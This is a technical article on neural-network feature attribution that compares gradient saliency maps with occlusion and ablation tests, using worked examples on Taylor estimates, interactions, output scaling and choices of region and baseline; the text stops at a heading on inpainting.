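# Gradients compared with occlusion and ablation in explaining neural networks

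## What a gradient and a removal test each measure

Feature attribution explains a single output of a model, usually a neural network, by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a numerical importance score. Two techniques date from the early years of deep image classifiers, and many later methods build on them. One computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The other covers part of the image, runs the network again and records how much the output changes.

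Removing an input or a component is the more direct test of whether it mattered, but it is slow, while computing a gradient takes very little compute. People therefore often have only a gradient when they want to know what removal would have done. The gradient is sometimes a good estimate of that effect, but the two procedures measure different things, and knowing exactly what each one computes helps show when the estimate is good.

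### The score

Both procedures explain a single number, called the score, which the person using them chooses. A classifier with 1,000 classes computes 1,000 raw numbers, called logits. A last step, the softmax, turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The score could be, for example, the logit for "dog", the probability of "dog", or the logit for "dog" minus the logit for "cat".

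The choice between logit and probability matters because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the logit for "cat" has fallen. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the logit for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which popularised gradient maps for image classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) plotted the probability in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which introduced the sliding grey square. Maps made by these two methods therefore explain different numbers, and that alone may account for a mismatch between them.

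### The gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, in which the score S(x) = w·x + b is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. They argued that the size of a pixel's weight in this model defines its importance. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but it behaves almost like a linear model very close to any one image. The weights of that local model make up the gradient, which is the set of partial derivatives of the score with respect to the pixel values.

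To compute the gradient, the network first processes the image and produces the score. A second pass then runs backwards through the layers, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one, and gives the derivative of the score with respect to every value in the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. If the derivative for one pixel's red value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005.

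To draw their map, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three magnitudes at each pixel. A bright spot on the map is a pixel where a very small change would move the score a lot, up or down. Other versions keep the sign. In Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a positive value means that raising the colour value at that pixel would raise the prediction, and a negative value means that it would lower the prediction. Neither version shows how the score would change if the pixel were removed.

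Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels in their gradient maps to lie on the object, so they turned the maps into boxes around objects and entered a localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had not been trained on any boxes. The gradient therefore tends to concentrate around the object. This is evidence of where the score is sensitive, but a map can locate a dog without showing how much the score would fall if the dog's face were removed.

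### The occlusion map

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a classifier recognises the object itself or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability the network gave the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, hiding the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the probability depended most on the wheel, even though the strongest pattern detector in a late layer responded to the lettering on the car.

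In modern terms this is occlusion: overwriting a region of the input and running the model again. The region is the set of pixels that go together, here a square. The value that overwrites them is the baseline, which stands for "absent"; grey is one candidate among several. The result is the removal effect:

removal effect = score on the original input − score with the region replaced

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) includes an example in which a network assigns a photograph a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowers the probability to 0.391, so the effect of removing that part is 0.441, a little over half of the original probability.

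Blue means different things on different maps. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability that remains, so a low, blue area on their map is an important one. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, describes the same picture as showing the reduction in score, which is the same information with the scale reversed. On the signed maps that Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) describe in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, red marks parts of the input that raise the score and blue marks parts that lower it. A blue patch on such a map has a negative removal effect, which means that removing it raises the score.

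Ablation means overwriting any value, whether a pixel, a word or the output of a unit inside the network. Occlusion is the ablation of an image region. (Engineers also run "ablation studies" of whole layers, as Zeiler and Fergus did, to find out how much each layer adds to a model's accuracy.) For text, the network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes the usual ablation, which sets a word's embedding to zero, leaves the other words unchanged and measures the difference in score. Some researchers remove the word from the sentence instead.

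Many methods explain a model by removing features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 and sorted them by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise the results. Occlusion, which slides a square over the image and reports the raw drop in the model's output, is one of the simplest.

### Two investments

An example from Ancona and colleagues separates the two quantities without any neural network. Two investments, x1 and x2, produce a total capital C after ten years:

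C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

Suppose that the investor has put 100,000 dollars into x1 and 1,000 dollars into x2. The total is then 115,000 dollars.

| Investment | Amount | Derivative of C | Removal effect (amount set to zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 100,000 | 1.05 | 105,000 |
| x2 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

(The paper prints 1,000 for the last figure. That is a slip, since only 10,000 agrees with the paper's own total.)

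An extra dollar in x2 returns nearly ten times as much as one in x1, so x2 has the larger derivative. The removal effect is larger for x1 by a similar factor, because most of the capital came from it. An investor would use the derivatives to decide where to put the next dollar and the removal effects to find out where the 115,000 dollars came from.

The ranking reverses even though the model is linear and its derivatives are exact everywhere. This counts against the starting point of Simonyan and colleagues, who held that the size of a pixel's weight determines its importance in a linear model. A weight is a rate per dollar, or per unit of brightness, and does not include the number of dollars. Multiplying the rate by the amount corrects the ranking, and in a linear model the correction is exact.

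The removal effects also depend on taking "absent" to mean zero. If the realistic alternative to putting 100,000 dollars into x1 had been putting in 95,000, the displacement (the actual value minus the baseline) would be only 5,000 and the effect 5,250 dollars, less than the 10,000 from x2. A removal effect is always relative to some baseline, so reporting it without the baseline is incomplete.

### Sensitivity and contribution

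The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if the input changed a little. A removal test measures contribution, which is how much higher or lower the score is with a feature's current value than if the feature were absent.

The following authors agree on this distinction but name it differently, and the word "saliency" has been used for both sides of it. Bastings and Filippova contrast sensitivity with "saliency", by which they mean contribution, whereas the "saliency maps" of Simonyan and colleagues show sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues call the two local and global attribution. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) places the plain gradient among "output-sensitivity" methods and denies that it yields attributions in the strict sense.

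Gradients and removal tests can differ widely on images. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels to show more of the rooster would raise the rooster score, so the gradient there can be large. Yet the flowers are not evidence of a rooster, and covering them with a grey square might leave the score about the same. That example is an argument about what can happen, but the paper also includes an observed case, in which a gradient map for a photograph of a volcano has large values on plain sky. Samek, Wiegand and Müller judge that the sky played no part in the classification, which could be tested by covering the sky in that photograph and measuring the change in the score.

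A removal test also shows whether a word counts for or against a label, which a map of gradient magnitudes cannot. Deleting a word that counts against the label raises the label's score. In a document that a network had classified as medicine, for example, Samek and colleagues found that words such as "astronaut" and "Shuttle" counted against that label.

Sensitivity is the right quantity for questions about small changes to the input. The standard example is the adversarial perturbation, a barely visible alteration to an image that changes its classification. Anyone building or defending against one wants to know in which direction the score moves fastest. A developer who asks whether the network used the dog or the lawn behind it, or which words it relied on to classify a film review, needs to measure contribution instead. Most people who ask for an explanation of a prediction are asking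 about contribution, and Ancona and colleagues say much the same.

Even a perfect removal test gives information only about the network. Greying out a wheel shows how the network's score depends on the wheel pixels, but nothing about cars themselves. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that users in high-stakes fields often mistake such a result for a causal claim about the world. They also argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because each defines importance in its own way. That is fair when nobody has specified what they want to know. But once someone has fixed the score, the region and the baseline, the removal effect is a definite, measurable number, and a gradient used to predict it can be right or wrong.

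### Why the gradient has to stand in

People who want to know the effect of removing part of an image can test it directly, but this takes many runs of the network. Each removal makes a new image that the network has to process from the beginning, while one backward pass gives the derivatives for all pixels.

Agarwal and Nguyen moved a square patch of 29 by 29 pixels across images of 224 by 224 in steps of 3. That gives (224 − 29)/3 + 1 = 66 positions in each direction, or 66 × 66 = 4,356 forward passes per image, plus one for the untouched original. Centring the patch on every pixel would take 50,176 passes, which they called prohibitively slow. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), perturbing single pixels can take several hours per image. Larger patches reduce the number of passes roughly in proportion to their area, but they also make the map coarser.

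Recent timings show the same gap on current hardware. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods, gradient maps and their close relatives take 21 to 40 milliseconds per image and occlusion takes 11 seconds. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports about 5 or 6 milliseconds for the gradient on two standard image networks and 201 to 238 seconds for occlusion, a ratio of around 40,000. The occlusion times in the two papers differ by a factor of about twenty. Patch size and step length alone could produce a difference that large, so neither paper's ratio holds for occlusion in general.

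Removal tests take much less computation on text. Bastings and Filippova point out that a sentence of n words needs n + 1 forward passes, so a twenty-word review takes only 21, and there is little reason to use a gradient instead. The removal test also needs only the model's outputs, whereas computing a gradient requires access to the network's internals. Someone who can reach a model only by sending it inputs can therefore use the removal test but not the gradient.

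Gradients are especially attractive when a network's internals are accessible and there are many images to explain. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of networks that classify prostate cancer, aims for explanations in close to real time. It compares slow occlusion maps with several single-pass methods that could replace them, most of them related to the gradient. It judges these methods partly by how well their maps agree with the occlusion maps.

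## Turning a gradient into a prediction about removal

*Beyond Occlusion* judges several fast methods by how well they agree with occlusion maps. Judging a gradient map this way first requires putting both maps in the same units, because a gradient is the rate at which the score changes with the input, while a removal effect is the amount by which the score changes.

### From a rate to an amount

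The conversion takes two steps. The first multiplies each partial derivative by the displacement, which is the actual value minus the baseline. The second adds up these products over every value in the region:

first-order estimate = sum over the region of (displacement × partial derivative)

For a colour pixel, the sum covers three channels, and for a word it covers all the numbers in the embedding, as in the experiments of Ancona and colleagues. Agarwal and Nguyen used patches of 29 by 29 pixels, so each patch has 841 pixels and 2,523 products. One forward and one backward pass give the products for the whole image. Adding them up at each patch position gives a predicted occlusion map, while computing the actual map took 4,356 runs of the network.

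Suppose a black pixel, with a value of 0, has a partial derivative of 5, the largest in the image. It is the brightest spot on a gradient map. If the baseline is also black, the pixel's displacement is 0, so the first-order estimate is also 0. This estimate is exactly right, because painting a black pixel black leaves the image unchanged. If the baseline is white, with a value of 1, the displacement is −1 and the estimate is −5, meaning that whitening the pixel should raise the score by about 5.

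Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, regard this dependence on brightness as a bias. Under a black baseline, a white pixel has a displacement of up to 255 and a black pixel has almost none, so the map favours white areas even when the object is black. The objection is fair if the map is meant to show which pixels matter in general, but not if it is meant to predict a removal test that uses a black square, since that test also barely changes black pixels. The remedy is to use a different baseline for both the map and the test.

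Gradient × input is the same calculation with a baseline of zero, and the shade that zero represents depends on how the images were prepared. Ancona and colleagues scaled their images of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the pen stroke was 1. Zero is then mid-grey, and a background pixel has a displacement of −1. If they had scaled the images from 0 to 1, a background pixel would have had a displacement of zero and therefore received no attribution.

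### What absolute values destroy

This conversion needs the signed derivatives of all the colour channels. The original maps of Simonyan and colleagues show only the largest of the three derivative magnitudes at each pixel, so a first-order estimate cannot be recovered from them.

Taking absolute values loses the most information where neighbouring pixels have opposite effects on the score. Suppose a score responds to an edge, S = 2A − 2B, where A and B are the brightness values of two adjacent pixels. If both pixels have the value 0.9 and the baseline is 0.5, both displacements are 0.4. Multiplying each gradient by its displacement gives +0.8 and −0.8, which add up to 0. This correctly predicts that covering both pixels leaves the score unchanged, since there is no edge between them before or after. With absolute values, the products add up to 1.6, and the region looks important.

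Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradient maps out of their comparison because they hide negative evidence. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) also exclude them in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, because an explanation with only positive weights cannot reproduce a model that has negative weights, even if the model is linear.

### The exact link: an average along a path

The first-order estimate uses the slope of the score only at the actual input, whereas the removal effect equals the integral of the slope along the whole path between the input and the baseline.

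Let feature i have the value x_i, the baseline b_i and the displacement d_i = x_i − b_i. Leave all other features alone and slide this one from its baseline to its actual value, so that at time t it has the value b_i + t·d_i. Write h(t) for the score at that moment. The removal effect is h(1) − h(0). By the fundamental theorem of calculus this difference is the integral of the slope h′(t) from 0 to 1, and by the chain rule h′(t) is d_i times the partial derivative of the score at that point. Therefore:

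removal effect of i = d_i × (average of ∂S/∂x_i as feature i moves from b_i to x_i)

Ancona and colleagues give this identity for a baseline of zero. The same argument applies to a region, but all its features move together. The region's removal effect is then the sum, over its features, of each feature's displacement times its average derivative along that joint path.

The gradient gives the slope only at the last point of the path. The error of the first-order estimate is therefore the displacement times the gap between the slope at the input and the average slope along the path. Han and colleagues use a sine function to show how wide this gap can be. In their example, the score is sin(x), the feature has the value 2π and the baseline is 0. The slope at the input is 1, so the first-order estimate is about 6.28. The removal effect is sin(2π) − sin(0) = 0, because the upward and downward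 slopes along the path cancel.

Integrated gradients also average the gradient along a path, but that path starts from a baseline for the entire image, so the pixels outside the region change too. The attributions of a region's pixels therefore do not necessarily add up to the effect of removing that region.

### Higher-order terms and interactions

A Taylor expansion describes a smooth function near a point by means of its derivatives at that point. Applied to removal, it divides the effect into the part that the gradient captures and the parts that it misses. Write g_i for the partial derivative of the score with respect to feature i and H_ij for the second derivative with respect to features i and j, both at the actual input. For a region R:

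removal effect of R = Σ g_i·d_i − ½ Σ H_ii·d_i² − Σ H_ij·d_i·d_j + terms of third and higher order

The first sum, over the features in R, is the first-order estimate. The second, also over the features in R, corrects for the curvature of the response to each feature by itself. The third, over pairs of different features in R, is the interaction between them. The minus signs arise because removal moves the features from the input to the baseline. Deng and colleagues measure displacement in the opposite direction, so their signs differ. If R contains only one feature, the third sum is zero.

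In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) use a small model that makes the interaction terms easy to follow. Its score for "study room" is

S = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

where each variable is 1 if the object is in the scene and 0 if it is absent. With all three objects present the score is 5. The derivatives, treating the variables as continuous, are 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and the lamp.

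| Objects removed | Removal effect | First-order estimate | Sum of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 5 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Desk | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Desk and lamp | 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| All three | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Removing either the desk or the lamp destroys the three-way combination, which is worth 2. Removing both loses that 2 only once, but the first-order estimate counts it twice. The second derivative for desk and lamp is 2, so the interaction term subtracts 2 and corrects the estimate. For removing all three objects, the first-order estimate is 9, and a second-order correction of −6 and a third-order correction of +2 bring it to the correct value of 5.

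Integrated gradients divide the value of the combination equally among the three objects. The shares add up to the correct effect of removing all three, but they understate the effect of removing only one or two.

In the 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues write that gradient × input gives a feature only its independent effect, which would be 3 for the book. That is true of a gradient taken at the baseline, where the other objects are absent. At the actual scene, the derivative for the book is 5 because the desk and the lamp are present. A gradient at the input therefore includes interactions with features that stay in place, but it is wrong about interactions among features that are removed together.

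In the earlier paper, Deng and colleagues also tested how well the first- and second-order terms predict an occlusion map. They trained networks on handwritten digits and measured the squared difference between the predicted and true maps as a share of the squared size of the true map. For a small fully connected network, this error was 0.05% with single pixels and 2% with patches of 4 by 4. For a convolutional network, it was 13% with single pixels, 21% with patches of 2 by 2 and 36% with patches of 4 by 4. Because these are squared quantities, an error of 36% means that the prediction was off by about 60% of the size of the true map, even though it used all the second derivatives and each patch covered only 16 pixels.

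Deng and colleagues class both single-feature occlusion and gradient × input as low-fidelity methods because neither accounts for interactions between features. They judge a method by whether its attributions divide up the whole output correctly. Someone who wants to know the effect of one particular removal has no reason to use that standard, because occlusion measures that effect exactly, by definition.

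### When the estimate is exact

The path identity implies that the first-order estimate equals the removal effect exactly when the slope at the input equals the average slope along the path. The simplest case is a constant slope. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the estimate is exact for every region and baseline.

Many image networks are linear in pieces. They consist of weighted sums and ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero when it is negative. As long as no unit switches on or off, each one either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, and the logit is a linear function of the pixels. The first-order estimate of a removal is therefore exact if no unit switches anywhere between the original image and the occluded one. (Where a network also takes the maximum of several units, the same unit has to stay the largest.)

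The first-order estimate can be wrong when a unit switches off between the input and the baseline. Suppose the score is ReLU(x − 1), with x = 3 and a baseline of 0. The slope at the input is 1, so the first-order estimate of the removal effect is 3. The actual effect is 2, because the score falls from 2 to 0. The unit switches off at x = 1, so the slope is zero for the last third of the way to the baseline. The average slope over the whole path is 2/3, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 3, gives the actual effect of 2.

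The second derivative at x = 3 is zero, so the Taylor expansion does not reveal this error. A ReLU network bends only at its switching points, so zero curvature at the input does not guarantee a good estimate. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not strictly apply to such networks and suggest analysing a smoothed version of the unit instead.

Ancona and colleagues give a more general result about when methods agree in their Proposition 4. It uses a property they call Sensitivity-n, which an attribution method has if, for every set of n features, the attributions add up to the effect of removing the whole set. Occlusion of single features satisfies it for n = 1 by construction, and integrated gradients satisfy it when n is the total number of features. The proposition covers these two methods, gradient × input, and two methods that pass relevance backwards through the network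 (ε-LRP and DeepLIFT). Under the proposition, all five satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and they then give identical attributions.

If the score is a sum of terms a_i·x_i plus a constant and the baseline is zero, all five methods give feature i the attribution a_i·x_i, and removing a set of features lowers the score by exactly the sum of their terms. The score must stay linear all the way to the baseline, including at every partly blanked input in between, so a network that is nearly linear only for tiny changes to a photograph does not meet this condition.

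The other half has a gap. Ancona and colleagues argue that any non-linear model must have two features whose joint removal effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The score x₁² + x₂² is a counterexample. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the separate removal effects are 9 and 4 and the joint effect is 13, so occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n although the model is not linear. Gradient × input gives 18 and 8, double the right values, so it fails Sensitivity-n. The example therefore does not refute the proposition as a claim about all five methods together, but it does show that occlusion needs only that the features do not interact, because their separate removal effects then add up.

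The first-order estimate can therefore be exact for each single feature even when the effects of removing features are not additive, as in the study-room model, where the features interact. In x₁² + x₂² the features do not interact, so their effects are additive, but the estimate for each one is twice the actual effect of removing it.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from axioms. Any attribution method that satisfies three common requirements equals gradient × input plus a remainder from the Taylor expansion. The remainder is zero in a linear model. One of the requirements is that the attributions add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline.

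### Choosing the output scale

One source of non-linearity is easy to avoid because it comes after the last layer of weights. With two classes, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a single logit z into a probability. Suppose z = 4 and one feature contributes 6 to z, so replacing that feature with its baseline lowers z to −2.

| Score | Before removal | After removal | Removal effect | First-order estimate |
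|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.863 | 0.106 |

The slope of the sigmoid at z = 4 is 0.982 × (1 − 0.982), or about 0.0177. Multiplying this by 6, the decrease in z, gives a predicted drop of 0.106 in the output. The true drop is 0.863, about eight times larger. The sigmoid has almost levelled off at z = 4 (an instance of saturation, which also occurs inside networks), but it passes through its steepest part on the way down to z = −2. The average slope along the path is 0.863/6 = 0.144.

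The first-order estimate can also be too large. If z = 0 and the feature again contributes 6, the slope is at its maximum of 0.25 and the estimate is a drop of 1.5, which is impossible for a probability that starts at 0.5. The actual drop is 0.498.

For a two-class model, the sigmoid multiplies every partial derivative by the same factor, so a gradient map of the probability looks identical to one of the logit once the colours are rescaled. The sigmoid does not shrink the removal effects evenly, however. At z = 4, removing a feature that contributes 1 to the logit lowers the probability by 0.029, about one twenty-ninth of the effect of removing the feature that contributes 6, whereas the ratio based on the gradient is one sixth. With more than two classes, even the pattern of the gradient map can change, because the gradient of a probability also includes the gradients of the other classes'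 logits.

Anyone using a gradient to predict the effect of removing a feature should therefore compute both quantities on the logit, then convert to a probability if readers need one. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* defines both on the logit and describes the result of a single backward pass as the logit's first-order Taylor term. If a rival class matters, the difference between the two classes' logits includes it and still avoids the softmax. The layers below the logit are still non-linear, so the gradient and the removal effect match exactly in the table only because the feature is assumed to act linearly on z.

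### Fitting a linear model in different neighbourhoods

Han and colleagues describe gradients and occlusion as two versions of one procedure, which fits a linear model to the network and uses the fitted weights as the explanation. The versions differ in the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs on which the linear model has to match the network. They also differ in the loss, which measures how far the linear model's scores (squared-error loss) or slopes (gradient-matching loss) are from the network's.

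| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus Gaussian noise, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | The input times a random factor between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | The input times a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
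| Occlusion | The input with one random feature set to zero | Squared error |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. This follows from the fit, because the set of weights with the smallest total squared distance to many slopes is their average. In the two rows that scale the input, the slopes are derivatives with respect to the scaling factor, so the chain rule multiplies the gradient by the input.

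The occlusion row fits the general definition less neatly. In their summary, Han and colleagues multiply the input by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which would blank out every feature except one. Their proof instead uses a vector with a single 0 and ones elsewhere, and the linear model predicts the drop in score when that one feature is set to zero. This is ordinary occlusion, but the linear model fits differences in the score, whereas in the general definition it fits the score itself.

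An earlier theorem supports the emphasis on neighbourhoods. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compared SmoothGrad with a continuous variant of LIME that uses no gradients. This variant adds noise to the input many times, records the scores and fits a linear regression to them. If both methods draw their noise from the same Gaussian distribution, both explanations equal, on average, the covariance between the noisy inputs and their scores divided by the variance of the noise. So a method based on perturbing inputs can agree with one based on gradients. Occlusion disagrees with the gradient because it makes large changes in one particular direction.

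Han and colleagues also ran a test on small networks, one of which predicted a country's life expectancy from 20 features. They ranked the features by each method, altered those ranked least important and measured how much the prediction moved. When they set these features to zero, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Gradient × input uses no information from the network beyond the gradient, so its similarity to occlusion in these results suggests that multiplying by the displacement accounted for most of the effect. The task was easy for such an estimate because the networks were probably close to linear. A plain linear regression predicted life expectancy almost as well as they did, with a squared error of 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ against about 8.2 × 10⁻⁵.

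*Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for linear models, the best feature ranking in the deletion test depends on how features are removed. In this test, an evaluator removes features from the most to the least important and checks how fast the score falls. If removal means setting a feature to zero, the best ranking is by weight times input, which gradient × input and occlusion both supply. If removal means adding uniform noise, the best ranking is by weight alone. The evaluator's choice of removal therefore favours one group of methods.

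### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues use this framework to derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Each linear model has a largest error over the input domain, and D is the smallest of these errors across all linear models. D therefore measures how far the network is from being linear. However well a linear explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least D.

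In the proof, the second neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to the input where the explanation's error is largest. The largest error on this line is therefore the explanation's largest error over the whole domain. This is at least D, because D is the smallest worst-case error that any linear model achieves.

In the sigmoid example, suppose the domain is the values of z from −2 to 4 and the explanation is the tangent at z = 4, which the gradient supplies. The best straight line over this range has a maximum error of about 0.10, so D is about 0.10. At z = −2, the tangent predicts a probability of 0.876, but the true value is 0.119, an error of 0.76. The theorem holds, but the minimum error it guarantees is far below the actual error.

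The theorem is also weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood has to reach the worst input in the domain, which for images may be a pattern of pixels that nobody would present to the network. If the network is linear, D is zero and the theorem has no content, as Han and colleagues point out. Because the theorem concerns one explanation in two neighbourhoods, it does not imply that a gradient must fail on the particular removal a user cares about, or that all methods predict its effect equally well.

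### Which neighbourhood to choose

Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first specifying a neighbourhood, and Sarpong and Commey take a similar view. Ancona and colleagues are more willing to name a default, which is the effect of a feature's presence on the output.

These positions are compatible under the theorem, because asking about a feature's presence specifies a neighbourhood, namely the inputs from which that feature is absent. They conflict over a further principle that Han and colleagues use to choose between methods, which is that a method applied to a linear model should return the model's weights. With continuous inputs, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass, while gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion fail because they return each weight multiplied by its input. Han and colleagues therefore recommend gradients and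 SmoothGrad for continuous data, or versions of the other gradient methods without the multiplication.

In the example of the two investments, the derivatives satisfy this principle but the removal effects do not. The principle has some merit, because an investor who knows the weights of a linear model can calculate the effect of any change by multiplying. The principle loses this advantage in a non-linear network, where the derivatives at one point don't determine the effect of a large change.

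The default of Ancona and colleagues is therefore the right choice for predicting removal, unlike the recommendation for continuous data. The relevant neighbourhood is the set of altered inputs that the removal test would produce, which depend on which features are removed together and what replaces them.

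## Choosing the region and what replaces it

Anyone who runs a removal test must choose how much of the input to remove at once and what to replace it with. Either choice can change the size of the effect, and the replacement can also change its sign. A gradient can predict the result only if the first-order estimate uses the same region and replacement as the test.

### How much to remove at once

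Ancona and colleagues made several occlusion maps of one photograph, changing only the size of the grey square. Only the maps made with larger squares focused on the main subject.

Removing one pixel often changes the score little because its neighbours carry almost the same information. Suppose the score is the sum of four neighbouring pixels, capped at 1, and each pixel has the value 0.5. The sum is 2, so the score is 1. Blacking out one pixel lowers the sum to 1.5 and blacking out two lowers it to 1, but the score stays at 1. Blacking out all four lowers the score to 0. A test of single pixels would therefore give each an effect of zero, although together they account for the whole score. The gradient is also zero for all four, so the first-order estimate correctly predicts no change from removing any one pixel but wrongly predicts no change from removing all of them.

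Ancona and colleagues saw something similar in a network that reads handwritten digits. They overwrote the pixels in an image of a zero one after another, once in the order of importance given by single-pixel occlusion and once in the order given by integrated gradients. The occlusion order changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients order had the larger effect. Integrated gradients had given high values to the blank area inside the digit, and they suggest that the pixels there have little effect individually but a considerable effect together.

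The shape of the region matters as well as its area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) erased either single pixels scattered at random or one random rectangle of the same total area from every photograph in a collection of bird photographs, then trained new classifiers on what was left.

| Share of the image erased | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
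|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A classifier could still identify most of the birds with 90% of the pixels removed if the remaining pixels were spread across the image. Removing scattered pixels takes away very little information, so a region meant to represent "the dog's face" has to be a single connected patch that covers the face.

Larger regions give a coarser map and usually a less accurate first-order estimate. Square regions don't follow the outlines of objects. Some methods instead use superpixels, which are connected areas of similar colour that tend to follow an object's edges.

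The step is the distance the square moves between runs. A small step, such as the 3 pixels Agarwal and Nguyen used, makes the map look smooth, but each value still belongs to a whole square and cannot show which of its pixels mattered. A step as wide as their square, 29 pixels, would reduce the runs from 4,356 to 49, but no single square would fully cover a small object lying across the border between two squares.

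Agarwal and Nguyen also made maps for 1,000 photographs using squares 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide, and each photograph's maps differed with the width. Filling the squares with realistic content instead of grey made the maps more consistent across widths on two measures of similarity and made little difference on a third. Some of the sensitivity to size therefore comes from what fills the square.

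In text, the smallest region is usually a token, which is a word or part of a word. Long inputs have too many tokens to remove one by one. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, ranks the tokens by attribution, splits them into at most 20 groups and removes one group after another. This takes fewer runs of the model, but it measures the effects of groups chosen by an attribution method.

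### Black, grey and other fixed colours

The simplest replacement is to fill the region with one colour. This requires no extra computation, anyone can reproduce it, and it shows only how the score would change if the region were a flat patch of that colour.

Filling a region with grey is often the same as setting it to zero, because the software subtracts the mean colour of the training images before the network receives a photograph. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that mean is a mid-grey. Agarwal and Nguyen's grey square is therefore a square of zeros, and gradient × input predicts its effect.

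Ancona and colleagues argue that zero is a reasonable replacement value because an input of all zeros is roughly neutral. If a network has no additive constants and every unit outputs zero when its input is zero, an all-zero image gives every class a score of exactly zero, and they report that the scores are often near zero in other networks too. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, object that this argument applies only to a completely blank image. An occlusion test blanks part of the image, and zeros next to ordinary pixels are not neutral because they create an edge. The objection is sound, so using zero to mean "absent" in occlusion tests is only a convention.

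Any fixed replacement colour fails where the image already has that colour. A grey square over a grey elephant changes the image very little, so the first-order estimate and the removal effect are both close to zero, as they are for a black pixel with a black baseline. Someone who sees the two agree might conclude that the elephant did not matter. Black has the same problem in brain scans, where much of the image is already black.

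A fixed colour can also leave the object's shape visible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value may not remove information. Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much remains by outlining the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filling the outline in four ways and running a classifier on the results.

| What fills the bird's outline | Photographs still classified correctly |
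|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
| A blurred copy of the bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Content from an inpainting model | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

### Blur and noise

Blurring a region removes fine detail but keeps its colours and broad shapes. It measures how much the score depends on that detail, and it takes very little computation. It is a poor way to test whether an object mattered, since the classifier still recognised more than a quarter of the blurred birds. In a second test, Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs, and the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. Jain and colleagues could often guess the class of a fully blurred photograph by eye. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* nevertheless calls blur and inpainting good candidates for erasing information. The bird test supports that advice for inpainting but not for blur.

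The network recognised the fewest birds when the replacement was random noise. A test with noise measures how the score changes when a meaningless texture fills the region, and it needs several runs with different noise because one draw may be unusual. The low accuracy may mean that the network lost the evidence for the bird, or that the noise itself pushed the prediction towards another class. Agarwal and Nguyen conclude from the accuracies that inpainting removes an object's telling features better than blur or grey. By the same measure, noise would be better still, so low accuracy alone cannot show that a replacement removes evidence cleanly.

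### Inpainting

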